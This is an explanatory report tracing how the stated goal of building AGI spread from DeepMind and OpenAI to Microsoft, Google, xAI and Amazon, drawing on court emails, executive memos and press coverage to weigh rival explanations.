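# How one AI lab's AGI goal becomes its rivals' goal

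## What does it mean for a company to aim at AGI, and how could the aim spread?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Around 2010, only a few small labs named it as their goal. It is now the stated goal of most frontier labs, the companies and divisions that train the most capable general AI models. Several have added the goal of building superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields.

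AI labs may have come to share the goal of AGI because rivals declared it, because they were responding to rivals' products, or because they had all read the same research and reached the same view. If declarations spread the goal, one company's choice of aim can change spending and safety practice across the industry, and one company's restraint might reverse those changes. But if every lab was just following the evidence, one company's choice or restraint would have little effect on the others.

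### What the term means

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, for systems that would rival the human brain and could take over nearly any operation that needs human intelligence, but few people noticed. In 2001 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the London lab DeepMind, came up with it again as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel and a colleague. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history. Their circle used the term to declare an ambition, long before anyone had agreed on a test for it. Mainstream researchers had turned to narrow tools such as face recognition, and the "G" marked out those who "still want to do the big thing", as Pei Wang, who helped organise the first AGI conference in 2008, told O'Brien for *Big Tech wants to build artificial general intelligence* (2024).

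OpenAI's charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* covered in April 2018, contains the most often quoted definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition ties AGI to jobs outside the laboratory, but it leaves a good deal open. "Most" could mean most tasks, most occupations or most of the wage bill, and "humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. When a system would qualify also depends heavily on whether physical labor counts. The standard itself changes over time, since work that machines do cheaply loses much of its economic value.

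OpenAI has not kept to this wording either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. The company's chief executive restated its principles in April 2026, keeping the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but not defining AGI (Altman (2026), in *Our principles*).

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind base their account of general intelligence on the mind rather than the economy. They divide it into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They propose to test a system on private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and report what share of those people the system beats. A system above the median on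 all ten would match at least half the sample in every faculty. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would still want further scrutiny.

A system could meet one of the two definitions without meeting the other. It might do most paid work better than people but remain below the median in, say, social cognition, which would satisfy the charter but not the ten-faculty test. A system could also pass the ten-faculty test without satisfying the charter, because beating the median adult at every faculty does not make it better than a surgeon at surgery, and the charter seems to require something closer to that. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with the largest gap in long-term memory storage.

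Superintelligence is easier to define relative to AGI than by itself. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, treats AGI as the point where AI can match people at all tasks and superintelligence as performance far beyond that. Many speakers now conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objected to this in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). He regards generality and level of ability as separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He thinks AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first, and he does not think today's models qualify.

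### Easy to announce, hard to check

A company that promises AGI runs much less risk of public failure than one that promises a product by a certain date, because it can choose among definitions of AGI afterwards. When Meta adopted the goal in January 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. Axios' *Meta joins general intelligence quest* (2024) observed that neither Meta nor its rivals could clearly define AGI or say how they would know they had achieved it.

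The same looseness makes it easy to announce success. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge whether the model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

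Better measurement has not settled what counts as AGI, as Astra's results show. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, the model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the launch, lists four incompatible standards: economic value at OpenAI, a profile of cognitive abilities at DeepMind, the acceleration of research at Anthropic, and learning efficiency for François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests.

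For some years, money depended on the definition of AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest partner. Microsoft's commercial rights covered only "pre-AGI technology", and OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites reporting that the two companies had privately agreed on a different test, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In April 2026 they changed the terms again. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* lists revenue payments that continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", a phrase that Willison (2026) reads as the end of the AGI clause. The companies thus turned first to a profit figure and later to calendar dates, both of which an accountant can check.

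The term "AGI" may still mean something even though its definition is disputed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares AGI to what philosophers call an essentially contested concept, one that rival parties keep using partly because each can interpret it in its own favor. Such a term can attract staff and investors, but two companies that announce the same goal may have little more in common than the word.

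### The companies

DeepMind, now part of Google, started in London in 2010 as one of the first companies to explicitly aim to build AGI. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in San Francisco in 2015 with the same aim. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already large businesses when they adopted the goal, Meta in social networks and advertising, Microsoft in software and cloud computing, and Amazon in retail and cloud computing.

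In China, DeepSeek grew out of the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023 and became widely known for its low-cost open models. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, has published the Qwen models since August 2023.

### Words, organisation and spending

"Taking up the goal" can mean at least three things, and a company may do one without the others.

The weakest way for a company to aim at AGI is to say that it does. In February 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "primary objective" on an earnings call (Alibaba (2025)). Much AGI language is what economists call "cheap talk", a statement that costs nothing to make. The Motley Fool, an investment site, counted 29 companies that had used such language in filings with the US securities regulator since 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*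 (2026). A filing may mention AGI as a risk rather than an aim, so the count measures little beyond the spread of the vocabulary.

Stating an aim can be risky, though, depending on the audience. According to a circulated transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in 2026 that AGI research came ahead of consumer traffic and enterprise revenue (TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026)). If the transcript is accurate, he told investors something they might not have wanted to hear, which makes the statement better evidence of intent than a slogan.

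The next level is organisation, which covers teams, mergers, hiring and job titles. Changing these takes more resources than giving a speech, but labels can mislead here too. Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence team ran the company's Nova models and the software behind its Alexa voice assistant, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). That is largely product work. Amazon folded the team into a larger unit with chips and quantum computing in December 2025 and cut jobs in it the following July, as PYMNTS's *Amazon Trims AGI Team to Focus on Core Initiatives* (2026) reported. Microsoft is nearly the reverse case. Suleyman formed a superintelligence team in November 2025 while rejecting "narratives about a race to AGI", and described its aim as systems that tend toward particular domains, such as medicine.

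Spending is the hardest level to fake, but also the hardest to interpret. On the day Wu named AGI as the objective, Alibaba also said it would invest more in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years than it had in the previous decade. Alibaba's *Scale Up AI Investments in Three Areas Over the Next Three Years* (2025) gives "clear and massive demand for infrastructure" as the reason and does not mention AGI. A data center can serve current cloud customers as well as future training runs, so a large budget shows that a company is serious about AI, but not necessarily about AGI.

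### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim at issue is that a follower adopts the goal because the leader declared it. If this is true, then had the leader done the same research and sold the same products but never named AGI as its aim, the follower would have adopted the goal later, in a weaker form, or not at all. The order in which companies declared the goal is not enough to prove this. DeepMind declared it before OpenAI, and OpenAI before Meta, but that could have happened even if none of them had influenced the others.

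The product explanation is that the follower was reacting to something the leader sold, above all ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. On this view, the follower would have done the same if OpenAI had released the chatbot without talking about AGI. This is plausible for spending and hiring. It is less convincing as an explanation of why so many companies mentioned AGI, since a company can build a competing chatbot without mentioning it.

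The common-cause explanation is that the leader and its followers saw the same technical evidence and drew the same conclusion. Agüera y Arcas's position gives this some support. If early language models were already general, anyone working closely with them could have noticed, even without a rival's mission statement. Liang seems to have reasoned similarly. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says he believes that machine learning leads inevitably to general intelligence.

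These explanations can all hold at once, for different companies or for different levels of adoption in the same company. They also overlap. OpenAI developed its language models in pursuit of AGI, so a rival that responded to ChatGPT was indirectly responding to OpenAI's goal. But a rival could do so without being influenced by OpenAI's declaration of that goal.

The timing of adoptions can help show whether companies take up the AGI goal because of rivals' declarations, rivals' products or technical evidence. If declarations matter, companies should adopt the goal soon after a rival declares it, even when no product is on sale. OpenAI's charter allows a test of this because it came out more than four years before ChatGPT. If products matter, adoptions should cluster after launches. If evidence matters, they should cluster after research results, and some companies should adopt the goal before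 any rival has said or sold much. Dates will isolate the effect of declarations better than they will separate the effects of products and evidence, because ChatGPT was both a product and a piece of technical evidence.

A company's stated reasons for pursuing AGI help somewhat in identifying what moved it. A follower moved by a rival's declaration should talk about the rival's ambitions, the danger of coming second, or the researchers it would lose by aiming lower. One moved by products should talk about customers and market share, and one moved by evidence should cite results. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the Chinese business publication 暗涌Waves, Liang's explanation was that AGI was "probably one of the hardest things we can do next", which mentions no rival. But few executives would volunteer that they had copied a competitor, so an admission would be strong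 evidence of imitation, while silence is only weak evidence against it.

Companies that have not adopted the AGI goal can help distinguish between these explanations. If declaring the goal puts pressure on rivals, companies that don't declare it should either be at a disadvantage, most visibly in recruitment, or not compete for the same researchers and investors. If the product explanation is right, they should either sell things a chatbot does not threaten or build a chatbot without adopting the goal. If a common cause led companies to the goal, the ones without it should be those whose scientists saw the same results and were unimpressed.

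However, a company that appears not to be pursuing AGI may be working on it secretly or may be barred from it by contract. In January 2024, Axios noted that Apple had not joined the quest for AGI, but added that such a secretive company could be pursuing it unannounced. Until 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, Fortune (2025) reported.

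## How did DeepMind's goal lead to OpenAI, and OpenAI's to Microsoft's investment?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build a machine with general intelligence. The company had almost nothing to sell, and when Google bought it in January 2014, its best-known result was a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The sale gave DeepMind Google's money and computers to pursue a goal that few researchers then shared. Less than two years later, OpenAI opened as a rival.

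Much of the evidence about OpenAI's origins comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. He sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in April 2026, and the witnesses included Musk, Microsoft executives and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On May 18 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (Associated Press, 2026). The claims against Microsoft failed for the same reason (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Musk Loses Blockbuster OpenAI Suit as Jury Says Too Late*, 2026). The jury did not rule on the allegations themselves, and Musk announced an appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality*, 2026).

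The verdict therefore did not settle whose account of OpenAI's early years is right. The parties also chose which documents to show. GeekWire, whose reporter read more than 200 of them before the trial, cautioned that the latest batch was a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. OpenAI has published its own selection. Still, the people who wrote these emails did not know how things would turn out, so the emails are usually better evidence of their motives than their court testimony years later.

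### Someone other than Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he gave the project a mission, "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", and suggested five overseers, including Musk, himself and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

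Altman's argument needs both of its premises, because he might have tried to stop AI if he had thought people could, and he could have left the work to Google if he had trusted it. He didn't need a rival to convince him that AI was inevitable, and he had already blogged about superhuman machine intelligence that February. But the urgency came from Google. Competition over products explains little of this, because neither Google nor DeepMind was selling anything like general AI in 2015. The email is therefore good evidence that a rival's pursuit of the goal can lead others to adopt it. However, it mentions Google rather than DeepMind, and Altman may have worried about Google's size as much as its aims.

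Both sides at the trial treated Google as the main rival. Musk testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI and that "there was no counterbalance", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). He traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the AI race with Google. The two sides had opposite reasons for telling the story, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single exhibit.

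The founders also considered how the announcement would look to researchers. Brockman had planned to name a budget of $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion, "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. He told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Economists would call the larger figure a signal, because researchers who could not judge the lab's prospects could still see how much money backed it. In the opening lines they drafted for the public, Musk and Altman wrote only of "advancing digital intelligence", a milder phrase than "the first general AI".

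DeepMind may have responded at once. On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had "just got word" that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. He proposed raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman was passing on a rumor, and the emails do not show what DeepMind offered, but OpenAI acted on the rumor. Brockman wrote two months later that OpenAI had raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000 the day after the launch and asked them to promise to ignore other offers. He also listed what competitors were paying, including $800,000 a year to one engineer at Facebook.

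In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He said it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of succeeding within two or three years was probably more than 10%, though perhaps not more than 50%, and argued that it was better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Musk was reacting to DeepMind's results as well as to its aim, or his own hostile reading of it. "They are obviously making major progress", he wrote, a few weeks after DeepMind had announced that its AlphaGo program had beaten a professional player at the board game Go.

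### The price of keeping up

OpenAI had stated the goal in 2015 but was not yet pursuing it at Google's scale. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, wrote to Musk that several key ideas for AGI were still missing, but that researchers would find them if they had enough hardware to run large experiments in seven to ten days. He estimated that Google Brain, Google's main AI lab besides DeepMind, had around 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train neural networks, and that Facebook's lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI's leaders judged their own position against these estimates, which were a competitor's guesses.

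OpenAI's founders agreed that they needed far more money but fell out over control. Musk wanted a majority stake in a new for-profit company. In September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman objected with the same argument that had justified creating a rival to DeepMind, that no one person should control AGI. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, so it made no sense to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk broke off the talks within minutes.

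They thought the gap with Google was still growing. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run AI at Musk's car company, Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk forwarded the count to OpenAI's leaders and wrote that they were "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses at about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing, and guessed that they had since doubled. He warned that a lab that published its research openly but could not compete might just be helping Google for free. He proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk agreed.

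Tesla stood to gain from that plan, so the two men were not impartial about OpenAI's prospects. Musk left the board in February 2018. That December he told the others that without a dramatic change their chance of being relevant was "0%. Not 1%". He said the effort needed "billions per year immediately" and that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

OpenAI's remaining leaders reached much the same conclusion about money. In March 2019 they created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. In the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, OpenAI said it expected to need "many billions of dollars" for computing and staff. The need to match Google had changed OpenAI's legal form before OpenAI was selling a product.

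### Microsoft hears about AGI and declines

Microsoft at first wanted OpenAI mainly as a prestigious customer for its cloud business. Hours after OpenAI launched in 2015, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, noticed that Amazon's cloud service was among the donors and asked his staff, "Did we get called to participate?" Microsoft won the account from Amazon in 2016 by supplying $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. GeekWire found an internal slide deck from that August in which Microsoft staff hoped for "thought leadership" and a "halo effect" for its Azure cloud.

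In August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for much more computing, about $300 million at list prices, to train a system that could play the video game *Dota 2* in teams of five. Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* reported that Jason Zander, who ran Azure, told Nadella the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue to make sense. Microsoft declined, and OpenAI took the project to Google, which it had been founded to counter.

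The executives' emails from these months are close to a natural test of whether a declared goal can influence another company, because the executives knew what OpenAI was aiming for. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* (2026) reports that Nadella wrote that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was "at verge of some big AGI breakthroughs", but that Nadella himself could not tell what research the lab was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited the lab about a year before. Eric Horvitz, another senior Microsoft scientist, had proposed to Brockman that they work together on using AI to extend human intellect instead of beating humans, but he sensed little interest.

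Microsoft's leaders worried more about Amazon than about AGI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", but he feared it might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Azure. Zander's worst case was OpenAI leaving, bad-mouthing Microsoft and sharing some big innovation with a competitor. The leaders saw some value in keeping OpenAI close in case it succeeded, but not enough to pay what Altman was asking.

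OpenAI set out its goal in its April 2018 charter. Microsoft did not invest until fifteen months later, and its executives then gave other reasons. This suggests that a declaration does not move rivals quickly by itself, though it may still have a slower effect through hiring and reputation. Even in the sceptical emails, Scott had noted that OpenAI was recruiting well and gaining credibility among AI researchers "very fast", and OpenAI's founders believed that their staff came for the mission.

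### What worried Kevin Scott

On June 12, 2019, Scott sent Nadella and Gates an email about OpenAI. Nadella forwarded it the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, calling it a "very good email that explains, why I want us to do this". Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), as the exchange is titled, is the best single document on Microsoft's motives and contains evidence for each of the competing explanations.

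Scott was interested in OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain because of "the scale of their ambition", which he said was driving the design of everything from data centers and chips to programming frameworks. He said he had been mistaken to be "highly dismissive" of the labs while they were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He started to take them more seriously when they used the same infrastructure to build language models "that we couldn't easily replicate". Then he looked into the gaps between Google and Microsoft in model training and "got very, very worried".

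Scott's most detailed example was BERT, a model that Google had published in October 2018. Its large version has 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns. Microsoft had Google's design to work from but still needed about six months to train a copy, because its infrastructure "wasn't up to the task". Google had already had the model for at least six months before that, so Scott reckoned it had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to larger models. He saw the effects in Google Search, which had just jumped by 10 percentage points on a measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and in Gmail, where auto-complete was "getting scarily good". He concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

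Scott thought ambition had led the labs to build the infrastructure that let them train the models. He also complained that Microsoft's deep learning teams were very small and that "their ambitions have also been constrained". If he was right, Microsoft would have to raise its ambitions to keep matching Google's models.

But the legible parts of the email never mention AGI, and by "ambition" Scott seems to have meant the size of what the labs were attempting. BERT came from Google's language researchers, not from DeepMind or OpenAI, the two labs that had made AGI their mission. It threatened Microsoft because it improved Google's search and email, which already competed with Microsoft's. Scott had known about the labs' ambitions for years without alarm, but his view changed when his own engineers struggled to copy BERT and Google's products got better. On this evidence, Google's products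 explain Microsoft's move better than OpenAI's goal does, although the struggle to copy BERT also gave Microsoft technical evidence about what large models could do and what it took to train them.

Confino's *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella* (2024) presents the email as a sign that both Google and OpenAI had spooked Microsoft. The unredacted text supports this only for Google, but most of the four pages are redacted, and an email with OpenAI in its subject line presumably said more about OpenAI than the public can read. The email became public in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google. Its exhibit number begins with "DX", which normally marks a defendant's exhibit, so Google probably submitted it. Google had an obvious interest in showing that Microsoft had fallen behind by investing too little. Nadella's reply suggests that he already wanted the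 deal, so the email may have justified his decision more than it caused it.

In a memo from the same month, which GeekWire described during the trial, Scott and Hood sought the board's approval to put $1 billion into OpenAI. Google had pulled ahead, Scott warned, and Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" its results. He thought that building a program without OpenAI would be "time-consuming and risky". He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure, meaning a customer whose heavy use of the system would show Microsoft what it needed to build. Google already had such customers in its own labs.

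People at Microsoft drew different conclusions from Google's lead. Nadella said in a deposition that Gates wanted the company "to just do our own". Nadella and Scott chose OpenAI because they had come to believe, on technical evidence, that its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. Hood expected Microsoft's main financial return to come from Azure revenue if OpenAI succeeded. She also doubted that the cap on investors' profits would restrain anyone, since it was "larger than 90% of public companies".

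When the investment was announced in July 2019, Altman said that creating AGI would be the most important technological development in human history, and Nadella spoke of democratizing AI and keeping safety at the center. But Microsoft's reasons for putting $1 billion into a company whose stated goal was AGI had more to do with Google Search, Gmail and the cloud, so it apparently funded that goal without adopting it as its own.

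### A one-way door

Within six months the partners had built a supercomputer on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more in 2021. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest a further $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. Microsoft had supplied the operating system for IBM's first personal computer in 1981 and ended up with the more valuable business. Musk's lawyer presented the email at the trial, where GeekWire covered Nadella's testimony.

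Nadella testified that the investment was a "one-way door". Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. It was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" and becoming heavily dependent on OpenAI, so he insisted on access to the resulting technology. Microsoft was a defendant, and stressing the risks it had taken helped its case. Musk's lawyer answered with a January 2023 memo that projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested. But the IBM email shows that Nadella already feared dependence in 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

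By 2022 Microsoft's money was also affecting OpenAI's priorities. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. According to her deposition, Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott required this figure to justify the next investment. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response.

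### Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after they disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about direction and safety. Anthropic has given two main reasons for building frontier models itself. It says some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems, so safety researchers need such systems to study. It also argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the developers who care most about safety should be at the frontier. The company hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safety practices.

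The argument from inevitability is close to the one Altman made to Musk in 2015. Altman and Anthropic's founders both feared the outcome of a race to AGI, and both decided to enter it. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, and Anthropic's founders wanted a lab at the frontier that was more careful than the existing ones, including OpenAI.

Altman and Musk came to the goal of AGI as outsiders reacting to Google, while Anthropic's founders had already been working toward it inside OpenAI. Several of them had also helped write a 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and size. They had produced some of the strongest evidence of where the field might be going, so they did not need to learn it from a rival's announcement.

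## Which companies took up the goal after ChatGPT, and what reasons did they give?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, none of the largest technology companies presented AGI as a company-wide goal. Google owned DeepMind but let it operate largely independently, and Microsoft had funded OpenAI without adopting its goal. By the end of 2025, Google, Amazon, Meta, Alibaba and Microsoft had all taken up AGI or superintelligence in some form, and two newcomers, xAI and DeepSeek, had aimed at AGI from the start. All of these declarations came after ChatGPT, so their dates alone cannot show whether the companies were reacting to OpenAI's chatbot, its ambition or what the chatbot revealed about the technology. The reasons executives gave and the teams they reorganised are better evidence.

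### Google brings DeepMind inside

Google's first fear was that ChatGPT would become an alternative to its search engine, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (December 2022). Someone in management declared a "code red" and told employees to move time and resources to AI projects. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, insisted that it wasn't him, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment*. He later confirmed the pressure inside the company and credited OpenAI with launching first, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*.

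Three years later, in December 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo because Google's Gemini models were gaining ground, and he promised a new reasoning model within a week, Fortune (2025) reported. Both labs wanted to build AGI, but each raised the alarm in response to a rival's product.

Google's leaders talked about AGI when they reorganised. On April 20, 2023, Pichai merged DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research to form Google DeepMind. In a staff note that Google published, he said the unit would ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI" and speed up progress. Demis Hassabis, its new head, reminded employees that many people had thought general AI "a farfetched science fiction technology" when he started DeepMind. He wrote in a note released by Google DeepMind (2023) that building it now required "greater speed" and simpler decision-making. Jeff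 Dean, who had led Brain, became Google's chief scientist. His first big project was a series of models, later named Gemini, that could handle several kinds of data.

Both notes also promised better products. Alba and Love (2023) in Bloomberg described the merger as Google's latest attempt "to keep from falling behind in the AI race".

In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* (July 2023), the journalist Nilay Patel asked Hassabis whether outsiders were right that ChatGPT's release had caused a panic and led Google to merge its labs. Hassabis accepted the timeline but called the connection "more indirect". He said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all had language models of roughly the same ability, so he was surprised by the public's appetite for the technology rather than by the technology itself. Google's leaders concluded that AI was moving from research into an engineering phase, which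 needed so much computing power that even Google had to choose which projects to back and stop duplicating work.

Hassabis had an obvious reason to make the merger sound calm and deliberate. But if his account is right, Google learned from ChatGPT mainly how many people wanted AI, and little about what it could do. That supports the product explanation over the common-cause one, at least for the timing of the merger. The goal was much older. Hassabis told Patel that pursuing general AI had been part of the agreement when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The merger moved the people who already had that goal closer to Google's main business.

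At a Google event in May 2024, Hassabis restated the aim of "building AGI". In late February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to the Gemini staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot", as 9to5Google's *Sergey Brin says 'final race to A.G.I. is afoot'* reported. The full memo appeared in *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'*. Brin thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended working about 60 hours a week and being in the office at least every weekday. He expected AGI to arrive when AI began to improve itself, so he ranked coding ability above everything else. He also wanted fewer filters on Google's products.

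Brin wrote the memo for employees rather than investors, which makes it better evidence than a speech. He justified the longer hours by pointing to competitors pursuing the same goal, which comes close to admitting that rivals' pursuit of AGI affected how Google worked. However, Brin was a board member without an executive post, and the memo did not change Google's official attendance policy, according to Ma (2025), in *Sergey Brin told Google's AI staff that working 60 hours a week*. Ma also wrote that ChatGPT had inspired Brin to return to work, while Brin had said he came back because "the trajectory of AI is so exciting". A rival's product, the state of the technology and a race for AGI all seem to have partly influenced him.

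Google's leaders still used similar language in August 2026, when Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. He told staff that AGI felt "close at hand". His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, promised to deliver the Gemini roadmap "as we progress toward AGI", and Pichai wrote of shaping "the future of AGI and science". Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported the change alongside Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Several leading researchers had left for competing labs, and the next major Gemini model was months late.

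### Musk enters as a participant

Elon Musk launched xAI on July 12, 2023, less than four months after he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on some AI development. On its website, the company gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", according to AFP's *Musk launches xAI to rival OpenAI, Google* (2023). Two days later, in a public audio discussion, Musk said the plan was "to build a good AGI" for that purpose and that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, reported that xAI had no products yet.

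Musk would not call a system AGI until it had solved at least one fundamental question, according to a summary of the discussion reproduced in *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. He thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of AGI by 2029 was right, give or take a year.

Musk's reasons were mainly about the other labs. Fortune (2023) reported that AGI seemed to him to be coming anyway, so he could be either "a spectator or a participant", and that he did not want one company to dominate it. Kyle Kosic, one of his first employees, who had come from OpenAI, said the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". Altman had made nearly the same argument to Musk in 2015, but now OpenAI was one of the companies that needed a counterweight.

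Of the companies founded or reorganised after ChatGPT, xAI best fits the explanation that companies adopt the AGI goal because their rivals have it. It had no chatbot business to defend, and its founder, Elon Musk, said he was entering because others were going to build AGI. But Musk had wanted to build AGI since at least 2015, so he did not get the goal from OpenAI's declaration. At most, OpenAI's progress convinced him to pursue it again through a company he controlled. He also expected commercial benefits, including for Twitter and Tesla, and said he wanted xAI to make a useful tool for consumers and businesses.

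The goal also spread through hiring. xAI had 12 founding staff, counting Musk, and most of them had worked at Google or DeepMind. Researchers who had spent years at organisations trying to build AGI did not have to learn of the goal from a rival's announcement.

### Amazon puts AGI in a job title

Amazon used AGI as a team label before its leaders said much about it as a company goal. In mid-2023 it named Rohit Prasad, who had led the Alexa voice assistant, head scientist for artificial general intelligence. GeekWire described the appointment as part of an effort to strengthen Amazon's AI work against stiff competition. That August, *Amazon Puts Alexa Leader Rohit Prasad in Charge of Generative AI Program* (2023) reported on a leaked email in which the chief executive, Andy Jassy, put Prasad in charge of the main large language model team and had him report directly to Jassy.

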